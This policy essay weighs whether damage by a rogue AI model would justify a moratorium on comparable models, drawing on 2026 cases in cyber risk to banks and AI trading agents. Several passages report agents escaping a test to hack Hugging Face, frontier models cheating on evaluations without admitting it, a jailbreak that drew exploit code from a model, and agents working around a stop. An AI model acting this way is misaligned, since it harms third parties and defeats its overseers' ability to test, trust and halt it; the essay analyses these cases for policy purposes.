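# Whether Damage by a Rogue AI Model Would Justify a Moratorium on Comparable Models

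## The argument for a moratorium and the terms it uses

A moratorium on AI models is a temporary ban on developing, releasing or using every model in some class. Suppose an AI model with millions of users sets off a breakdown in the financial markets, or breaches a defence network, without being told to. A government must then decide, probably within hours and on poor information, whether to stop that model, every similar model, or none. One argument for a moratorium is that the government should stop every similar model until someone has found and dealt with the cause.

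*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), compares two smaller versions of the choice, both from 2026. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable systems. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Weeks later, AI agents (models that act through software with little supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were. The June order was an export control and Hugging Face relied on its own defences, so neither stop rested on a law written for AI.

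### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A widely available model could cause severe damage.
2. The damage would reach the financial system or national security, not only one firm.
3. Comparable models share the cause.
4. A halt would reduce the risk.
5. No milder measure would do nearly as well at lower cost.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. Someone who thought each premise was 80 per cent likely to be true, and treated them as independent, would have to put the chance that all five are true at about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not really independent, and a government may reasonably act on a one-in-three chance when the stakes are high enough. Still, the calculation helps guard against giving too much weight to a vivid disaster, which is evidence mainly for severity.

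Evidence that a model could do severe damage consists largely of forecasts. Semafor reported an MIT survey in which 272 experts considered 24 categories of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe before 2030, meaning a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants that the Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and cost little. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei is well informed, but his fear is about more capable successors, and nobody has yet observed anything close to such damage.

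A large loss does not necessarily disrupt the whole financial system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, five times the survey's threshold for a catastrophe, yet markets keep functioning because the cost is spread across many victims and many months. A far smaller loss could do more harm if it froze a payment system for an afternoon. The argument therefore concerns systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm or service spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) makes the broader claim that if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from going rogue, much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk. That claim depends heavily on whether researchers do lack this control, and on whether a badly behaved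 model would cause an essential service to fail.

There is better evidence that models from different companies share faults. Amodei thinks the Hugging Face break-in should not be treated as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) tried to cheat, and none reliably admitted it. Cheating on a test is less serious than attacking a third party, but OpenAI's agents attacked a third party while cheating on a test.

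Whether a halt would reduce the risk depends largely on what people do while it lasts. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. These objections to a long halt on development are much weaker against taking a released model out of use for two weeks. Even that may not fully work because, according to Perez, many parties share control of an AI agent, so a stop at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and the agent may work around the stop. A halt can also take tools away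 from defenders, because a model that can exploit software flaws can also find them for repair.

The more models share the fault that caused the damage, the stronger the case for a moratorium, but the less likely it is to stop them all. If only one company's models have the fault, there is no reason to stop the others. If every capable model has it, a moratorium would also have to cover foreign models and models that anyone can copy, and it has little chance of doing so. The argument is strongest when a few companies under one government's authority share a fault that their rivals elsewhere lack.

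Finally, a defender of a moratorium has to explain why less drastic measures would not work nearly as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on the power to shut models down, lists several measures short of shutdown, including slowing a model's output, disabling one capability and moving dependent services to an earlier version.

Each 2026 case bears on some of the premises more than others. The banks' alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the experiments with AI traders test how bad the damage could be and how far it could spread. The OpenAI break-in tests whether the cause is shared. Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, tests whether a halt can work. The June suspension and the Kill Switch Act show what a government might do instead of halting a whole class of models. Bills to stop such classes, and older halts in other industries, test the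 last three premises together.

### Rogue models, misuse and the kinds of halt

A rogue model pursues a goal, or takes harmful actions, that neither its developer nor its user intended. In misuse, a person does the harm and the model is the tool. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives a recent example of each: OpenAI's agents, which organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks, and Claude users in unnamed countries who attempted research that could help in building bioweapons. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Amodei wrote in November that preventing misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Preventing loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trained the model, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it,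 and whether the developer will hold it back. A faulty filter needs to be improved, but a rogue model gives more reason to doubt the model itself and others trained in similar ways.

Some disasters would involve neither a rogue model nor a wrongdoer. For example, thousands of trading agents could crash a market if each followed a sensible instruction to limit losses and they all sold at once.

Whether a government can halt a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can withdraw it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. No one can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can copy and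 run it. A government could forbid companies to offer such a model as a service or to release the next one, but existing copies would remain.

Public debate often confuses suspensions, moratoriums and permanent bans. A suspension takes one named model out of use, usually until its developer meets a condition. A moratorium is also temporary but covers a whole class, such as all models of a certain kind. For example, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until a law was in place to protect the public from AI's dangers. A permanent ban has no planned end. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI and impose a moratorium on advanced development until a new federal regulator has its rules and reviews in place.

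A slowdown does not stop development outright. The "pacing" that Amodei called for in September "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to Martin, many in the industry prefer this approach because they believe that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. They consider an indefinite pause impractical, but think that slowing down somewhat might let the guardrails catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. A voluntary delay by one company is neither a suspension nor a moratorium, even if headlines describe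 it as one.

A halt can apply to development, release or use, and stopping one does little about the others. Anthropic's training delay applied to development, its April decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public applied to release, and the June order applied to models already in use. A ban on public release, if one had been in force in July, would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out, because they did so during an internal test. A ban on development would not remove models already on the market.

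### Four ways to define "comparable"

A moratorium on "comparable models" needs a rule for deciding which models are comparable. At least four rules are possible, and they would cover different sets of models.

One rule is based on training compute, the amount of computing used to make a model. The Kill Switch Act uses a version of this rule, covering systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A compute threshold is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Because the Act sets its threshold in dollars, a model of a given size could also fall below it as computing prices drop.

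Measured capability is a more direct indicator of the danger. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But the result of a capability test depends on what is tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A test of the public product, with its safeguards, might clear Fable 5, while a test of the underlying model would give the same result for both.

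A third possibility is that "comparable" models are those that share a design or a supplier. The June order in effect used shared design, since it covered the two models built on one base but not Anthropic's other models. A rule based on the supplier would have covered them all.

The fourth rule is a test for a shared flaw. The order followed a report that a certain way of prompting Fable 5 bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could reproduce that exploit.

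The models covered by a moratorium therefore depend on how "comparable" is defined. If it means models with the same design, a halt covers two models. If it means models from the same supplier, it covers everything Anthropic sells. If it means models that showed the behaviour in the report, it covers at least nine models from three companies in two countries, several of them far less capable than Fable 5. A rule based on exceptional hacking skill would cover Mythos 5, perhaps Fable 5, and none of the other eight. A rule based on compute would cover high-compute models from companies the report did not concern, and could miss a model that used less compute but behaves the same way.

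Anthropic argued in June that if a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block) were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and a supporter of a moratorium could accept the point as a reason for a wide halt. But the argument shows that the choice of flaw can determine how many models count as comparable before anyone has asked how dangerous the flaw is. Which models count should depend on what caused the damage, and investigators may not know that in the first days, when the pressure to act is greatest.

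### Timeline for 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **2 June:** President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI which, as Perez notes, declined to authorise mandatory government approval of new models.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners.
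- **12 June:** The US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, a day after the government lifted the controls.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
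- **23 July:** Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives.
- **By 28 July:** Anthropic, which had not signed an open letter defending open-weight models, stated that it had never advocated banning them, as Willison (2026) recorded.
- **28 July:** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
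- **26 August:** OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.
- **3 September:** Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, in a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
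- **12 September:** Amodei called for pacing the frontier and, as Perez records, won support before the day was out from the leaders of three rivals: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.
- **29 September:** President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
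- **30 November:** Amodei disclosed Anthropic's training delay and proposed principles for AI legislation, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- **2 December:** The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviewed those principles alongside OpenAI's own interest in pacing.

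## Claude Mythos and the fear of an attack on the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company judged that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to organisations that could use it to repair important systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

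On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not come. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources read Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. By the end of the week, the Bank of Canada had held a similar meeting with Canada's main lenders.

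Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, described the delay as "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had worked out what to do. This was a limited halt, in which one company voluntarily kept one model off the open market with no fixed end date.

The fear of an attack on the banks was a fear of misuse, since Mythos broke into systems when a user told it to. A payment system outage does the same harm whether the model caused it on a user's instructions or on its own. But a government that fears misuse can still let trusted people use the model, while one that fears the model itself may not want anyone to run it.

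### What the model could do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* contains the most useful independent measurements. In the institute's exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests only one skill, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

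These figures were out of date within weeks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview captured the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also captured a second network, which the original version had failed to capture, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because big banks are presumably among the better-defended targets.

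The results from real software are harder to discount. Anthropic reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. None of the published examples came from a financial institution, as Bloomberg noted, but banks use many of the same operating systems and browsers as everybody else.

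Mythos was not the only such model for long. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes on a problem that takes a human expert about 12 hours. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) argues that many more such models will follow. The board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, says that developers trained these models to write good code and that the hacking ability was a by-product. If so, comparable models do share the danger, but it comes from a skill, which is harder to remove than a defect because a model that can repair code can usually see how to break it.

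### From a break-in to a financial crisis

An attack has to pass through several stages to become a financial crisis, and someone has a chance to stop it at each stage.

An attack can affect many institutions at once if it disables something they all use, such as a cloud provider, a common piece of software or the system through which banks pay one another. The Bank of England set out three scenarios. In the middle one, the large banks defend themselves well and AI models still cannot reliably beat a well-defended target, but an attack on a smaller supplier that many firms share causes disruption. Even if the attack only partly succeeds, the supplier may shut its service down as a precaution, which also cuts off its customers.

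Backups can break this chain. The Bank is considering whether the most important systems should meet a higher standard. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers reinstall everything from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service in the meantime. Backups help less if every client needs the same supplier's engineers at once, or if the attackers corrupted the data weeks before anyone noticed, because the copies will be corrupt too.

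If the service stays down, firms cannot settle, meaning they cannot complete the payments and securities transfers they owe. Banks rely on money coming in during the day to cover money going out. A bank that fails to pay in the morning may leave several others short by the afternoon, even though nobody has yet lost any money.

Central-bank lending is well suited to this stage. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to pass on government securities it had already paid for, and the Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The bank repaired its software and the problem did not spread.

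Next, liquidity, the ready cash that lets a sound firm pay its bills on time, becomes scarce because firms hoard it when they cannot tell whether a late payer has a computer problem or is going bust. In the Bank of England's worst scenario, disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and confidence suffers most if nobody can judge the scale of the attack while it is happening. Heavy borrowing already in the markets would make this worse, because funds that cannot renew their loans have to sell assets. Losses from AI trading could also start a crisis at this stage, without any break-in.

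A central bank can still lend, and on a larger scale, but only if it can value borrowers' collateral and send them the money. If the attack has damaged the settlement system or the records of who owns what, this usual remedy may be unavailable when banks need it.

In the last stage, depositors move their savings and lenders refuse to renew short-term loans. Banks then sell assets at a loss to pay them, so a computer fault can make a sound bank insolvent. Deposit insurance removes most small savers' reason to withdraw their money. A government can also close the banks for a few days by declaring a bank holiday, as President Roosevelt did across the United States in March 1933. Deposits returned when the banks reopened, largely because people believed that officials had checked the banks. A holiday after a cyberattack would give engineers time to work, but it would also stop wage and bill payments,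 and officials would have to show that the systems were clean before people would trust them again.

A good deal has to go wrong before a cyberattack damages the whole financial system, and the record is fairly reassuring. The European Systemic Risk Board observes that cyber incidents in finance have mostly hurt single institutions rather than the wider system. The board worries that this record depends on advanced attacks being expensive, rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Cheap automated attacks could change all three conditions at once. The safeguards are also not independent of each other, since an attack on a central settlement system would weaken several at the same time.

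Switching off the model helps most before the first stage or while the intruders are still working. Once payments have stopped, switching it off does not restart them, and the engineers making repairs may want to use it.

### What the authorities asked for

Financial regulators took the danger seriously from the start. In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) formally warned that the models were a source of systemic risk and that it saw no fully effective way to contain that risk. By then, the European Central Bank had told the large banks it supervises to produce plans by the end of October.

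The Bank of England's July report is the most careful of these assessments. It argues that whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how far the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms adapt. In its best scenario, defenders stay ahead but face constant repair work and occasional outages. In its worst, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws grows sharply, and attackers can use the same flaw against many firms at once.

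The Bank concluded that limits on access to the models may "buy defenders time" but would probably not prevent misuse indefinitely. Attackers can get round safeguards, hijack accounts or steal the model. Prices are also falling, and open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best hosted ones. This is a serious objection to a long moratorium that covers only hosted models, but a much weaker one to a short moratorium, because the defenders lacked time.

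On 28 August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally. The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) summarises the letter, in which Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises for finance. He asked governments, as a priority, to support the safe and responsible release of models, and asked firms to make sure that they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* adds that, in Bailey's view, many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy the most advanced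 models.

None of these bodies asked for a moratorium. Bailey asked for safe release, which presupposes that companies will keep releasing models. The European Systemic Risk Board wanted measures to give EU institutions adequate access to new models. It had a concrete reason, since the June order against Mythos 5 had just cut off European defenders along with everyone else.

The regulators' silence about a halt shows that the people who know most about how a payment system fails did not think it was the obvious response, but it is limited evidence against a moratorium. Central banks supervise banks, and they have neither the power nor the expertise to decide whether a laboratory should train its next model. The Financial Stability Board promised only to look at what it could do within its own mandate. A supporter of a moratorium could also use Bailey's point about missing protocols to ask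 why anyone should release such models before the protocols exist.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyber incidents, and that authorities would rehearse in December how they respond to several simultaneous incidents. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of the firms that replied expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

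### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, and their preparations included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

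Ori Segal, a security executive, does not think this was the disaster that the bank chiefs had heard about in April, though it looks like it at first sight. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he points out that the hijacked tool was one of Binance's own and argues that it was the only new element. The other steps needed no AI. He therefore sees the victim's use of AI, rather than any use by the attackers, as the change.

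If Segal is right, AI contributed one step to a long operation that otherwise relied on patience and deceit. A company's own AI tool is attractive to an intruder because it may already have access to systems that an outsider would have to break into. The remedy is to limit what the tool can reach and require a person's approval for large transfers. Only a moratorium on use would have removed the tool, but it would have been far more disruptive than these safeguards and would not have stopped the sham interviews.

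The loss does not seem to have spread to the wider financial system. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published about a month after the theft, describes spillovers between markets as limited and the UK system as resilient. It attributes the recent volatility to energy supplies, government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' earnings. The European Systemic Risk Board had sketched three scenarios in July, and the outcome resembles the mildest, in which criminals ruin several cryptocurrency firms while most banks suffer only minor losses.

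One likely reason is that banks do not need Binance to pay each other. The thieves took a very large sum but did not disable anything the rest of the system depended on, so the chain stopped at its first stage. The theft is therefore good evidence that a single intrusion can cost billions, but not that such a loss brings down a financial system. But it is only one case, and a theft of the same size from a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers in a market, might have a very different outcome.

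### The case for hardening the targets first

Most of these authorities have settled on much the same policy of strengthening the targets and getting the best models to defenders before attackers have them. One advantage is that a bank that can rebuild its payment systems in a day is safer against Mythos, a rogue agent and a thief with a false CV. Another is that the policy doesn't require anyone to decide which models are comparable or any foreign government to cooperate.

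The policy has also helped organisations find and fix software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the scheme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models, including a successor called Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers of access.

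Its weakness is that finding a flaw has become much quicker than fixing one. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, work out which systems contain it, write and test a repair, and install it without breaking anything. Old systems and outside suppliers make this even slower. By 22 May, according to the Bank of England, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much commercial software relies. It had reported 1,596 of them, about 7 per cent, to the people who maintain the code.

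Even if Anthropic made all of those reports in the 45 days after 7 April, it was reporting about 35 a day. At that rate, the remaining 21,400 or so would take around 20 months. Many of them will turn out to be false alarms or trivial, and the pace should rise as models help to check and repair code. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are reported. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

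Repairs can also help the attacker. Software makers have usually had about 90 days to fix a serious flaw before its finder published it, and attackers then needed more time to turn the flaw into a working attack. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that models can now use a newly issued repair to identify the flaw it fixes and produce an attack within hours. Any bank that has not installed the repair by then is exposed.

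Yet a bank that rushes may cause the outage it is trying to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The board cites estimates that this outage, which involved no attack, cost the 500 largest US companies alone more than $5 billion, not far short of the Binance theft.

Defences are also uneven, because smaller firms have fewer specialists and less money, and an attacker needs to find only one overlooked weakness. Project Glasswing had about 200 participants after its June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need tools of this kind.

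Hardening therefore takes time, and in April defenders had that time because Mythos Preview was kept off the open market. To that extent, the regulators' policy depends on a small halt. The same reasoning could support a wider but temporary hold on the general release of every model with comparable hacking skill, provided that defenders kept their access and rivals elsewhere did not catch up first. It does not support a halt on all use, which would take away the scanning tools before most of the repairs were done. The Bank of England notes that firms may come to rely on a handful of AI providers for their cyber defence. If they do, a government that ordered every comparable model offline overnight would itself cut off a supplier that many banks share.

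## AI trading agents and the risk of a market crash

A market can crash without anyone hacking it. Two of the best-known trading disasters came from ordinary software, years before anyone let a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) place a trade.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers often hold a position for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and then repeatedly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers intended to keep the contracts. The fall in futures prices spread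 to individual shares as other firms' systems stopped trading. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, and the market had temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system ended the fall in futures by automatically pausing trading for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Prices began to rise when trading resumed. Most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. US regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of what had happened.

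Knight Capital was a broker that handled more than a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. Incoming orders triggered a disused function on that server, which kept buying and selling because it could not register that the orders had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the server sent out millions of others, and Knight traded 397 million shares. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. The trading ended only when Knight shut the system off. The firm lost more than $460 million and investors had to rescue it within days, but the market as a whole kept working.

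Neither program was pursuing a goal of its own. Knight's loss came from one firm's mistake, and a halt on comparable software would have been pointless because no other firm is known to have had the same forgotten function on its servers. The Flash Crash is the more worrying precedent for AI because most of the programs involved worked as their owners intended, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another.

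### Why similarity matters

Suppose a news feed carries a false report that a company is under investigation. Thousands of investors use trading agents that run on the same model, and the model responds to the report by selling. The orders arrive within a few minutes, faster than bargain hunters can absorb them, and the price falls. The falling price and the losses on their holdings then trigger sales by some of the agents that didn't respond to the report. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, add more selling, and each round of sales lowers the price further and triggers more sales.

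The danger depends on how similar the traders are. If the errors of any two traders have a correlation of r, then n traders count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent traders. Ten traders therefore count as ten when r is 0, but as only one when r is 1. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a million traders count as no more than two.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues measured r for small language models betting on which of two answers to a question was true. For ten copies of one Llama model, r was about 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies instead of ten made almost no difference. Across four model families, r within a family averaged about 0.68. Between different families, r was about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to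 about 2.2 independent ones.

The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose each of 1,000 traders buys or sells a random amount. If they act independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about 32 times one trader's typical order. If their orders have a correlation of 0.70, the imbalance is about 837 times a typical order, or 26 times what it is when they act independently. The price moves until someone takes the other side of that imbalance.

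The 0.70 figure is not a reliable estimate of the correlation between real trades. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which models may share because they learned from the same text, and real accounts differ in their cash, holdings and instructions. But one result suggests that the similarity would be hard to remove. In one family of models, r rose from 0.56 to 0.80 when the developer added preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people like. Most commercial models go through some version of this training.

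Using models from rival companies may not help much either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trading that mispricing did not explain. This part was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. However many models were added, the variance of their average would not fall below roughly half that of a single model, so by the formula even a very large crowd would reduce variance only about as much as two independent traders. The sample is small, since seven models make only 21 pairs. But if the pattern holds, the third premise of the case for a moratorium, that comparable models share the cause, is more plausible here than in most of the other cases, and will become more so as models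 improve.

### Herding and shared mistakes

Similar traders can also make a market work better when they agree on a price that is close to right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share whose fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. As the models' share of the traders rose, the price stayed closer to fair value. With only models trading, the price differed from fair value by an average of about $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

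The researchers then gave every model the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all describing the displayed fair value as 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, whereas all three models had done so every time with neutral commentary.

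This experiment probably overstates how easily agents would mislead one another in practice. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether the models followed instructions, and there was no sceptical investor to profit from their mistake. It still shows that testing one model by itself could miss the danger, because a regulator who tested Sonnet with accurate information would have approved it.

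Experiments at the Federal Reserve seem to suggest that AI traders herd less than people do. Herding here means ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, using four language models in their place. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier traders' decisions. The models relied on their own clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They set it aside because of others' trades at most 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people, and then tended to bet against the crowd.

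The two results are compatible because the clues in the Federal Reserve's laboratory were private. If a thousand agents read the same bad news, all of them will sell, even if each follows only its own information. Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the risk from many firms using the same model. Their work is good evidence that AI traders are less prone than people to copy each other, but very little evidence of how those traders would react to a false headline that reached all of them. They also found that models herded more when told how to maximise profits, at least when herding was profitable, and a bank would probably give its agents similar guidance.

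Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models share some of human investors' bad habits, such as expecting recent price trends to continue, and that these habits measurably affect market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put six agents through 50 rounds of a standard pricing experiment, found that different models behaved very differently. How closely models resemble each other appears to depend on the task.

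### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, come closest to testing every step from a headline to a market crash. They first showed three recent models a fake, unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating a company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

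The researchers also replayed old hoaxes, including a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account about explosions at the White House. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases and identified the hoax in most of the rest. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96 per cent. Gemini had apparently memorised the hoax without learning to question similar claims, so tests that use famous past events may make a model look safer than it is. Luna nearly always held its shares because the report needed confirmation.

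Wang and Saxena then let agents with these habits trade a single stock, priced at $100 a share, in a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5 per cent, in 2 per cent of runs. The market crashed in 30 per cent of runs with 150 DeepSeek agents and in 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used.

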